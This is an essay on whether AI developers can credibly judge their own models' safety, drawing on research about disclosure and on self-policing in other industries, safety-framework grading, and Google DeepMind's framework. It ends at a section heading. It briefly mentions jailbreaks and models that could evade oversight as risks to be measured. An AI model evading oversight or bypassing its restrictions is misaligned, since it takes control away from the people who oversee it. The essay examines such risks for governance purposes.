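Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that safety work competes with other uses of its money. Disclosure is a common remedy for conflicts of interest because it is inexpensive and lets people judge for themselves. It works if people who learn of the conflict discount the conflicted party's claims by about the right amount.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found two reasons why disclosing a conflict of interest may not protect people from biased advice. People generally discounted biased advice too little, even when they knew about the adviser's conflict. Disclosure could also make the advice more biased. Some advisers exaggerated more because they expected the listener to discount what they said, and some because they felt entitled to exaggerate after giving fair warning.

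Disclosing a conflict of interest backfires when it increases the adviser's exaggeration by more than it increases the client's discount. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an adviser who hides his conflict overstates a value by $4, and the client subtracts $1 out of general caution. Her estimate is then $3 too high. If the adviser admits the conflict, he may overstate the value by $8 and she may subtract $3, which leaves her estimate $5 too high.

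The same three researchers examined both motives again in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) and found that each can lead advisers to give more biased advice after disclosure. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy later ran a market in which advisers told clients about the values of jars of coins and had reputations to protect. Mandatory disclosure could still make the problem worse, though it might be unnecessary where advisers had to compete for clients.

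But the evidence is mixed. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge that feedback, penalties and professional norms reduce the harm in some laboratory experiments. They argue that these experiments are often unrealistic because they make it too obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. That's a fair objection, since real bias is rarely so obvious, but Cain also co-wrote the 2005 paper, so he has a stake in the answer. The safest reading is that disclosure sometimes helps and sometimes backfires, and that nobody should rely on it alone.

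Disclosure by AI developers is probably more useful than disclosure by these advisers. The audience for a safety framework includes rivals, journalists and specialists, who are better placed to discount a claim than a single client judging a jar of coins. A developer can also disclose more than its conflict of interest, by publishing its test questions, results and failed attempts for other people to check. Saying only "we profit if this model is released" leaves readers to guess how far to discount the safety claim.

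### Whether the public discounts company claims

People seem to distrust self-assessment by AI companies, at least in general. In a survey experiment with 3,002 people, companies gained approval for having their AI audited, but less if they did the audit themselves. In a seven-country experiment reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), people chose between packages of AI rules whose features varied at random, and they preferred public oversight to self-regulation by companies. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, an ordinary poll of American adults, found that 43% think industry-drafted rules are designed mainly to benefit the companies, while 9% think they are mainly meant to protect the public.

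None of this evidence measures whether people discount a particular safety claim by the right amount. In Cain's experiments, clients who knew about their adviser's conflict of interest still trusted the advice too much. A better test would show people a real developer's safety claim about a model, tell only some of them who had done the testing, and compare their confidence in the claim with what independent testers later found.

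### From small tasks to large companies

Most of the laboratory tasks were short and paid a few dollars. A release decision can take weeks and involve billions, which gives managers more reason to be careful and more reason to want a particular answer. The experiments also tested individuals. In a company, a colleague from another team may catch a biased judgment, or everyone in the room may own stock and have the same bias. Which happens more often at AI developers is unknown.

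The Gujarat study avoids some of these problems because its auditors were doing their usual paid work. But audits there were cheap and some auditors skipped the measurements, so the study's figure of 29 points can't be used to estimate the error rate at a company that spends heavily on testing. Pollution is also easier to check than the risks of an AI model. Two competent laboratories that sample the same chimney should get similar numbers, but two competent teams may disagree about whether a model gives a novice "substantial" help with a pathogen.

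Nobody has randomly varied how AI developers are assessed, and there are too few developers to repeat the Gujarat experiment with them. Researchers could randomise tests instead of companies. Each time a developer evaluated a new model, they could pick a fifth of the tests at random for outsiders to repeat. The gap between the two sets of results would give a first estimate of the bias. The developer would generally have to agree, because outsiders need access to test an unreleased model.

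## What other industries' self-policing shows

Critics of AI developers often compare them to tobacco and oil companies to warn that a company can promise safety for decades while doing harm. Other industries have also judged their own safety, some for longer than AI companies have existed, and their results vary considerably.

### Tobacco and oil

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, warns that superhuman AI could kill everyone. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, which gives only its author's views, objects to OpenAI's principle of "embracing uncertainty". The author argues that a company should wait if nobody knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe, but OpenAI treats the uncertainty as a reason to build and learn.

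The essay compares this with two advertisements. In the "Frank Statement" of 1954, tobacco companies responded to the evidence on lung cancer by saying that numerous scientists questioned "the validity of the statistics themselves". In 1997 the oil company Mobil wrote about the causes of global warming, "We just don't have this information today." The Frank Statement also promised to put people's health before every other business consideration. In 2006 a US federal court found that the tobacco companies had deceived the public about smoking for decades.

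In all three cases, a company cited open scientific questions while it continued to sell its product. But the tobacco companies and Mobil used doubt to make the harm seem less likely, while OpenAI says the harm could be severe. Some AI safety research also requires capable models, whereas finding out whether smoking causes cancer didn't require selling more cigarettes.

In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (Astral Codex Ten, early 2023), the blogger Scott Alexander compares OpenAI with an oil company. He imagines ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists ask once climate change becomes a real threat, and pumping oil as usual until then. He finds such a promise more believable from OpenAI, because every half-degree of warming does some damage, while AI may be fairly harmless until it reaches a certain level. A company could therefore sensibly build now and become careful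 later. He still doubts the plan, because each advance brings dangerous AI closer and leaves safety researchers less time.

Alexander wanted OpenAI to say exactly what would trigger its promises, as an oil company might commit to changing course at 1.5 degrees of warming. The capability thresholds in today's safety frameworks are triggers of this kind. But an AI developer usually decides for itself whether its model has reached a threshold, whereas the oil company would not be the one measuring global temperature.

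BP made a real promise, unlike the imaginary one from ExxonMobil. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter from the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, compares BP's statements with its record. In a review of 2009, BP called "no accidents, no harm to people and no damage to the environment" a fundamental goal, and reported that injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999. During those years, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people, and its pipelines in Alaska leaked more than 200,000 gallons of oil. In April 2010, a BP well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig, killing 11 people.

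BP's safety figures may have been accurate, but investigators of the Texas City explosion found that managers measured and rewarded personal safety, which covers slips and sprains, and neglected the maintenance and design that prevent explosions. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it reduced the share of harmful replies in ordinary chats, which is easy to measure, but learned little about whether its model could help cause a catastrophe. BP is a more useful warning for AI than tobacco is because BP openly acknowledged that its work was dangerous, and its managers may have believed what they said about safety.

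### Research that the seller pays for

Drug companies fund and often run the trials of their own products. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, has repeatedly compared these trials with others. One review, led by Andreas Lundh, analysed 48 earlier studies. According to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*, it found that industry-sponsored research was more likely to report that a product worked, less likely to find harms, and more likely to recommend the treatment. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that the 2017 update, which drew on 75 studies comparing more than 8,000 trials, had the same or similar results.

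These differences don't prove bias on their own, because a company may pay only for trials that it expects to succeed. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* makes a closer comparison. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials that industry paid for alone and 80% of trials where it shared the cost. Even this gap could partly reflect which trials outside funders choose to join.

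Sponsors have many opportunities to influence results. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 industry-sponsored trials published in the leading medical journal *The Lancet* in 2008 and 2009. Academic authors entered the data without involving the sponsor or a contractor in only one trial. A sponsor can get a better result without falsifying anything, by testing its drug against too low a dose of a rival's or by emphasising the favourable outcomes.

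Like drug companies, AI developers choose which tests to run and which results to highlight. But a drug company must persuade a regulator that its product works and is acceptably safe before selling it, while AI developers in most countries need no such approval.

Companies can also influence outside research. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compare large technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's funding of science. They argue that such money improves a company's image, affects which questions academics study, and helps the company find sympathetic researchers. At four leading universities, more than half of the AI professors whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies.

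There are good objections to the comparison. Abdalla and Abdalla count who received money but, unlike the drug reviews, don't show that recipients reached different conclusions from other researchers. AI research also needs computing power that many universities can't afford, so a professor may take a company's money for reasons unrelated to the company's opinions. And tobacco companies paid for research largely to cast doubt on a well-established harm, while the worst harms from AI are still predictions. Abdalla and Abdalla's evidence shows that many academics have a conflict of interest, but not how much it affects their work.

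### Ratings that the borrower pays for

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Companies that issue bonds pay agencies to rate them, and want high ratings, which lower the interest they pay. Investors want accurate ratings but use them without paying. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the business, and many politicians and regulators believed that more competition would improve the ratings.

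Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, tested this by studying the growth of a third agency, Fitch. In the typical industry, Fitch issued less than a tenth of corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but its growth varied by industry. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate but only from 12% to 15% in air, sea and road transport. This variation let them check whether the two older agencies' ratings changed more in industries where Fitch grew more.

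Where Fitch had a larger share of the market, the older rating agencies gave higher grades, and those grades were less informative about the value of bonds and worse at predicting which companies would default. In one version of the analysis, companies with low grades were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with high grades where Fitch had a small share, but only 2.2 times as likely where it had a large share.

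Companies' accounts predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch grew, so the explanation probably isn't that default was harder to predict there. Becker and Milbourn suggest that an agency stays honest partly to protect its future profits, and that those profits shrink when a rival arrives. Borrowers may also take their business to whichever agency rates them more favorably. For government debt, though, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* suggests that competition has the opposite effect, as it finds a weaker tendency to inflate ratings for the sake of market share.

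If AI developers choose and pay their third-party evaluators, adding more evaluators could make testing more lenient, because developers could replace strict ones, much as plants in Gujarat could replace a strict auditor. Competition among developers can also weaken their incentive to protect their reputations, since a good reputation is worth less to a company whose rivals are likely to take its future profits.

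### Boeing as its own inspector

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft before airlines in the United States can fly it. It delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's own employees, called authorized representatives, who know the aircraft well. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX under this system in March 2017. Within about two years, two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor sent false readings to flight software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

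*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's report on its 18-month investigation, blames Boeing's technical assumptions and secrecy, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". It attributes the poor oversight to regulatory capture, in which an industry bends a regulator towards its own interests and away from the public's.

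The committee also found "inherent conflicts of interest" in the arrangement, according to Business Jet Traveler. In some instances in 2016, an authorized representative raised concerns inside Boeing but never passed them on to the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design enough to address them. One of Boeing's test pilots took about ten seconds to respond to an MCAS fault, though federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four. Boeing did not tell the FAA about this and was not required to.

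Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had followed the rules. The committee replied that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the rules were defective. An AI developer could likewise follow a safety framework that is itself defective.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and other accounts put more of the blame on the airlines' maintenance and pilots. Flying had become much safer over the previous two decades, while the FAA was already delegating work to manufacturers. So delegation can work, at least when bad news reaches the regulator. At Boeing, employees who were supposed to serve the FAA but depended on Boeing for their careers did not pass on some of the bad news.

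### A chemical code without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public came to distrust the whole chemical industry, and the share with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a safety and environmental code that all its members had to adopt. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed codes like this only in industries that the public or the government already distrusted.

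The code listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Companies chose their own targets and assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but had never done so when King and Lenox studied the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

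American law requires factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals, so King and Lenox could check the code's effect without relying on the association. They followed 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by toxicity, and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and products.

Companies in the programme were dirtier than comparable companies outside it, and they improved more slowly relative to their sectors. The second result is weaker, because it lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, and because members may have reported their pollution more honestly than others did. The study doesn't prove that the code slowed members' improvement, but it gives good reason to doubt that the code made them cleaner. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly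 half over the period, and non-members began improving faster after 1990, possibly because the code drew public attention to the companies that hadn't joined.

King and Lenox argue that a code without penalties attracts companies that want its good name without doing what it requires. They also point out that the chemical industry was protecting its reputation, which it could improve by changing public opinion as well as by polluting less. Fishermen who agree to limit their catch don't have that alternative, because they go hungry if the fish disappear.

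The industry later strengthened the code. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to the criticism by citing a new management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. Chemical Processing later called the code's mandatory compliance and auditing "remarkable". The study's results apply only to the earlier version, which most resembles the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which let developers choose their own thresholds and carry no penalties.

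### The nuclear operators

Self-policing seems to have worked best in American nuclear power. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the utilities that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In *Hostages of Each Other*, the standard account of how INPO changed the industry, Rees considers the institute a surprising success.

INPO sends teams, including experienced staff from other utilities, to inspect every plant. *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*, in Oil & Gas Journal, reports that they inspect 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, the industry helps develop the standards but INPO decides on them, and INPO staff brief each company's chief executive directly. Ho Nieh, who chairs the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission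 (NRC), told Camacho (2026) in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

INPO has no legal authority over the utilities, as GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) notes, but the NRC and insurers give it leverage. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown the NRC its private assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. Rees calls the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Insurers consult INPO's standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. The commentator Devanney adds that the federal Price-Anderson Act in effect makes nuclear plants insure one another, so every utility has a financial stake in the others' safety.

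INPO's share of the credit is uncertain. The United States has had no accident comparable to Three Mile Island since 1979, but such accidents are so rare that a clean record is weak evidence, and the NRC also tightened its rules after that accident. The evidence on everyday reliability is better. Camacho cites 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimating that INPO's work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

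Utilities' financial interests made the job of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) easier. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, says recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so a utility that follows INPO's advice often saves money. An AI developer that delays a model usually loses money, at least in the short run.

### What set the nuclear operators apart

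| | Who set the standard | Who measured | Who could punish | Did one company's failure hurt the rest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trials | Regulators, though the sponsor designs the trial | Mostly the sponsor | Regulators, by refusing approval | Only a little |
| Credit ratings | Each rating agency | An agency paid by the borrower | Investors and regulators, but slowly | Partly |
| Boeing 737 MAX | The FAA | Largely Boeing employees | The FAA | Mostly Boeing itself |
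| Responsible Care | The trade association | Each company | The association, which expelled nobody | Yes |
| INPO | INPO, with the industry's help | INPO and staff from other utilities | The NRC, with pressure from insurers and other utilities | Yes |

Chemical companies and nuclear utilities both suffered when another company in their industry had an accident, but self-policing worked better among the utilities, so a shared reputation isn't enough. The utilities also had inspectors from outside the plant and a regulator that could close it. The FAA could ground Boeing's aircraft, but that power was of little use before the 737 MAX crashes because the agency depended on Boeing for information. Reliable self-policing seems to require both honest measurement and a real penalty.

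Inspectors for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) come from elsewhere in the nuclear industry, not from the plant they inspect. This worked because their own employers would suffer if they missed something. A credit rating agency is formally more independent of the borrower, but it gains from being lenient. How much a checker would lose by missing a problem may therefore matter more than whether it belongs to the industry.

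Five cases with one clear success can't establish any of this firmly, since INPO differed from the others in many ways. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, used a much larger sample of American industrial plants under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to study when a promise to self-regulate led to better compliance. Companies were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. Companies with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through, so self-regulation was least dependable for the companies that most needed to improve. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace enforcement.

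They also found that companies kept their promises more often when they made them without an explicit threat of punishment. A company that volunteers is more likely to mean it, and close supervision can then help it persist, so this finding is compatible with King and Lenox's view that penalties are probably necessary. AI developers made many of their early commitments voluntarily, which is a good sign on this evidence, but no regulator was watching them closely at the time.

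### Where AI differs

AI is harder to measure than any of these industries. King and Lenox could check the chemical companies' claims because the law made plants report how many pounds of each chemical they released. They thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. No comparable unit exists for a model's ability to deceive its users or help make a weapon, and even a strict inspector with INPO's access might not know what to look for. So self-policing will probably work less well in AI than it has elsewhere.

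AI developers also publicise the danger of their products, which gives lawmakers and the public a warning that tobacco companies denied smokers by insisting their products were safe. But a warning can also serve as advertising. Alexander quotes the writer Brian Chau's suggestion that a company seems more exciting if it calls its technology dangerously powerful than if it simply praises itself. Alexander isn't sure whether that is too cynical, and notes that OpenAI has expressed concern about safety since it was founded. BP's record suggests that a company can admit a danger without controlling it.

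The small number of frontier developers should make self-policing easier. INPO had 27 members by the NRC's account. That was few enough for chief executives to know and embarrass one another, and there are fewer frontier developers. But Rees points out that government regulation limited competition between the utilities, so they could share what they learned without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers, and antitrust law may limit how far they can punish each other. Any standards body they create, including one modelled on those in finance, would have to deal with both problems.

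It is also unclear whether one developer's accident would hurt the rest. After the Fukushima disaster in Japan in 2011, Germany decided to close its nuclear plants, though they belonged to different companies on another continent. But when the Deepwater Horizon commission questioned the whole oil industry's safety culture, the American Petroleum Institute replied that a single incident shouldn't cast doubt on everyone, according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. Companies that believe this have less reason to police one another. A major AI accident might bring strict rules for every developer, or might just send customers to a competitor. A law that made developers share the cost of one another's accidents, as nuclear utilities do, would give them a stronger reason to care about one another's safety.

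Finally, AI changes much faster than nuclear power. An inspection every 24 months suits a reactor that runs for decades, but an AI developer may release several generations of models between inspections. The chemical industry took more than ten years to add outside verification to its code. Both industries also acted only after a disaster. That is a poor approach for AI, because its first major accident could be far worse than Three Mile Island.

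INPO now faces a version of this problem. Dozens of young companies, many of them founded by technology entrepreneurs, want to build new kinds of reactor. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Oklo, which has Altman's support, hoped to join within the year, but an adviser to another company, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully. The NRC also plans to inspect power plants less often, which Nieh justifies by citing the industry's strong safety culture. INPO may therefore have to win over companies that resemble AI developers much more than the old utilities did, with less help from the regulator.

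## Criteria for judging a plan from its text

A developer can commit in its safety plan to the kind of outside inspection that nuclear operators accept, and readers can check the plan for that commitment before any model causes harm. Several groups have tried to make these checks systematic by grading plans against a fixed list of criteria.

### From a rubric to percentages

In 2024 Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a rubric with seven criteria, each graded from A to F, but left it to others to grade the companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first published in December 2025 and since revised, builds on their work. It objects mainly that a company can't tell from a broad criterion such as "robustness" what it would have to do to earn a better grade.

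SaferAI, the nonprofit that carried out the study, used 65 narrower criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs itself, and the four areas count equally. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 10% for a bare mention, 50% for a moderately detailed treatment and 100% for an exemplary one. Commitments worded as "we will" score higher than those worded as "we may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed it.

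One criterion is whether a company describes the harm it is unwilling to accept. Meta scored 75% because it lists catastrophic outcomes for each type of risk, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it refers to "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase.

Overall scores for the 12 companies ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. SaferAI acknowledges that low scores may be natural in a young field, since older industries had decades to develop their methods. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

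Almost no company has a process for identifying kinds of danger not already on its list. None states how likely a severe harm must be to become unacceptable, or sets a firm numerical standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions). Seven of the 12 companies score zero on internal audit, and no company promises not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

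The gap between typical and best practice is widest in governance, where the median score is 20% and the best practices combined would score 75%. Appointing a risk officer or an auditor doesn't require a scientific breakthrough, so the immaturity of AI safety research can't explain much of this gap. Governance rules also limit managers' freedom to launch products, which may be one reason companies have been slow to adopt them.

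The scores measure only what companies have written. A company with excellent unpublished procedures would score badly, and a company that set a threshold too high to catch any dangerous model could still get credit for having one. SaferAI also discloses a conflict of interest, because it helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third with 24%. The study graded Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which Anthropic rewrote in February 2026.

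### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers research, test results, incidents and company structure as well as the frameworks. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, organised it under 37 indicators in six areas, and sent it to seven outside reviewers. Each reviewer graded the areas that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades.

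The table shows the overall results and two of the six areas. "Existential safety" means a company's readiness to control future AI that could match or exceed human abilities. The last column gives SaferAI's overall scores for comparison.

| Company | Index: overall | Index: safety framework | Index: existential safety | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | D+ | 34% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | 33% |
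| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | 20% |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | F | 21% |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D− | F | Not graded |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | F | Not graded |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | 16% |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | Not graded |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | Not graded |

Letter grades can exaggerate small differences. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), the previous edition, OpenAI scored 2.31 and received a C+. Its score has since fallen by only 0.03, but its grade dropped to a C.

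Even the companies with the best frameworks did poorly on existential safety. Reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy" for such systems and scored above the rest only because of their research and support for outside researchers.

On enforcement, the Future of Life Institute concludes that the published frameworks "have weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits, or a clear statement of who decides. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that advises on whether safeguards are sufficient. xAI has no procedure linking a breached threshold to the decision to release a model, so its thresholds are not binding. The reviewers also criticised four companies, including the top three, for weakening their promises to pause.

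Anthropic's grade for its framework still rose from C+ in December to B− in July, although one reviewer wrote that the company's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Reviewers praised the framework's detailed definitions, its named safety officer and its provisions for outside review. Averaging their grades may have hidden a disagreement among them. A framework can also gain more marks for added detail than it loses when the developer drops a demanding promise, so readers should look at the promises separately from the grade.

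### How far to trust the graders

The graders don't always agree. SaferAI scores Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while the Index puts Google DeepMind well ahead. AI Lab Watch, another rating project, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI explains that it read only the frameworks, where Meta makes firmer commitments, while the others also counted factors such as research. The one-point gap also means little because many of the underlying scores move in steps of 25.

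Agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks. The Index grades safety frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and draws on SaferAI's evidence, though its own reviewers assign the grades. Both also depend on what companies choose to publish, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are true.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that its review panel includes prominent researchers and advocates who share its concerns, such as Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj. Some of the indicators also favour companies that cooperate with the institute or agree with its outlook. One is whether a company answered the institute's survey, which four of the nine did not. Another is whether it endorsed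 a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but people can be biased towards a cause as well as an employer. It keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the advocates graded more harshly than the others. A harsh panel would lower every company's grade without changing the order much, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the Fs. SaferAI's scores are easier to check because it publishes its reasons for all 780 of them.

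Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises open models. Mistral publishes its models' weights, so customers can adapt a model and add the safety controls they need. It also argued that letting a few companies privately decide what is safe for everyone is itself a risk, and that open models allow independent scrutiny.

This objection is partly fair. One indicator measures whether a company stops users from removing safeguards by retraining the model, and this is very hard to do once the weights are public. But Mistral got an F for its safety framework because it promised at Seoul to publish one and has not done so. A company that releases weights can still say which capabilities would lead it to withhold a model. It arguably has more need to, because it can't recall the weights afterwards.

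### Six things to look for

A reader can't apply 65 criteria in an hour. The six below cover most of what the graders found missing, and each limits one way a developer's own interests could influence the result.

| Look for | Ask | Which part of the conflict it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable thresholds | Could two strangers with the same test results agree on whether the model had crossed the line? | The developer writes the standard and could interpret a vague one in its own favour |
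| A named decision-maker who can stop a release | Who is it, and can the executives overrule them? | The people who judge the model may also gain from its launch |
| Safeguards tied to thresholds | Does the plan state the required protection in advance? | Otherwise managers decide how much is enough when a delay would cost the most |
| Outside verification | Must someone independent check the tests and safeguards? | The developer tests its own model |
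| A cost for amending the plan | Does a change need notice, published reasons or anyone else's consent? | The developer can move a threshold that its model is about to cross |
| Notice of deviations | Must the company tell outsiders when it breaks its own rules? | The developer controls the evidence, so a broken promise may never come to light |

The criteria depend on one another. A precise threshold without outside verification may only make it easier for a developer to see what result to aim for, as with the pollution limits in Gujarat. Disclosing deviations from a plan does little good if the plan's rules are too loose to break.

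### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, is a useful test because it is detailed in some places and vague in others. Google published it on 17 April 2026, and it was still the latest edition in late September, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026).

Google has five capability thresholds, which it calls "critical capability levels". They cover help with weapons of mass destruction, help with cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, accelerating AI research, and automating AI research. Version 3.1 added two lower "tracked capability levels" for dangers that are significant but not severe. One of them covers models that may be able to evade basic oversight. Each critical level also has an "alert threshold" slightly below it. A model that reaches the alert threshold might reach the critical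 level before the next full assessment.

#### Measurable thresholds

A model reaches the weapons threshold if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google doesn't say how much harm is severe or publish the scenarios it uses to judge. The threshold for automating research is more concrete. A model reaches it if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost, but only Google can see whether that has happened.

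A model reaches the threshold for accelerating research when it has caused AI progress to speed up "substantially". OpenAI has shown that a developer can be more exact. One of its thresholds is an improvement equivalent to a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google admits that its assessments will often be partly subjective, and the same is probably true of every developer's assessments.

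Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are easier to change than they used to be. Under version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), if a model triggered an alert while still quite far from the critical level, Google might respond by adding more assessments. Under version 3.1, it may respond by changing the alert threshold, provided it judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant. This can be sensible, since an alert that comes too early is of little use. But it also allows Google to change a threshold that its own model has just reached, without having to publish the old threshold or the new one.

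#### A named decision-maker

According to the Future of Life Institute, it is unclear which body inside Google DeepMind can halt deployment independently of its executives. The framework supports this criticism. Google promises not to release a model that has reached a threshold until "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. This is a real approval requirement, but Google does not identify the function, say who appoints its members, or explain whether executives can overrule it. The one-paragraph section on governance names no person, committee or board.

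Google's framework used to be more specific about who would approve the company's response to an alert. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes version 2.0, which named three councils as examples: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Trust & Compliance Council. Google removed the names in version 3.0 and has not restored them. A reader can't tell from the current framework whether the councils still exist or have the authority they need.

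A body named in a plan may not be independent. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) describes how Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer made release decisions together, before the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust considered them. OpenAI's leaders could reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, though a board committee oversaw their decisions. Executives had great influence at both companies, but outsiders at least knew whom to hold responsible.

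#### Safeguards tied to thresholds

Google does best on security. For each critical level, it recommends a degree of protection for the model's weights, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. Version 3.1 raised the recommendation for weapons, cyber attacks and manipulation from level 2 to "2+", which adds measures against dishonest insiders and well-funded criminal groups. Google recommends level 3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research and level 4 for models that automate it. SaferAI gave Google 75% for linking security to capabilities in this way, one of its highest marks.

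These levels are only recommendations. Google may use a lower level if it judges its security adequate, for example because it matches other companies' protection of similar models. It may also decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

The safeguards against misuse are less definite. Google lists measures it "may" use, such as monitoring and checking users' identities, and may choose among them only after a model reaches the threshold. It requires safeguards only for release outside the company, so a model that could help make a weapon can continue training without them. For models that automate AI research, the rule also covers high-risk uses inside Google, which is sensible because such a model could do harm before any customer has access to it.

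The framework also contains a form of competitor clause. When Google assesses the risk of a release, it may consider whether similar models with weaker safeguards are already public. If they are, its own release probably adds little danger. But Google makes this comparison itself, and it has an incentive to find the models similar.

#### Outside verification

Google promises to involve outside experts "as needed" and says it may engage governments and others where appropriate. It doesn't commit to having anyone independent repeat its tests or audit its compliance. Google uses outside testers in practice, but it could stop without breaking any promise in this text.

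#### A cost for amending the plan

The text sets few conditions for changing the framework. Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review a new version, and Google doesn't have to give notice, explain its reasons or obtain anyone else's agreement. Rijo counts four editions in 23 months. Some of the changes, like the higher security levels, made the framework stricter.

Google does let readers trace the changes. It lists all four editions on its *Frontier safety* page, and version 3.1 ends with a summary of what is new. But the summary doesn't mention the new freedom to move alert thresholds, unless Google meant to include it under "more detail on our risk management process". A reader has to compare the two versions line by line to find it.

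#### Notice of deviations

At least once a year, Google reviews whether it has followed the framework. The results go to the same unnamed internal bodies, and Google doesn't promise to publish them. It "aim[s] to share" information with governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". Under the framework alone, outsiders would have to discover for themselves any breach that didn't meet those conditions.

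## Checks on whether companies did what they promised

Researchers, journalists and campaigners have compared some of the developers' promises with what the companies did afterwards. The widest check covers promises that 16 companies made to the US government. Others each cover one promise by one company, and the company and the people checking it often disagree about what the promise meant.

### The White House commitments

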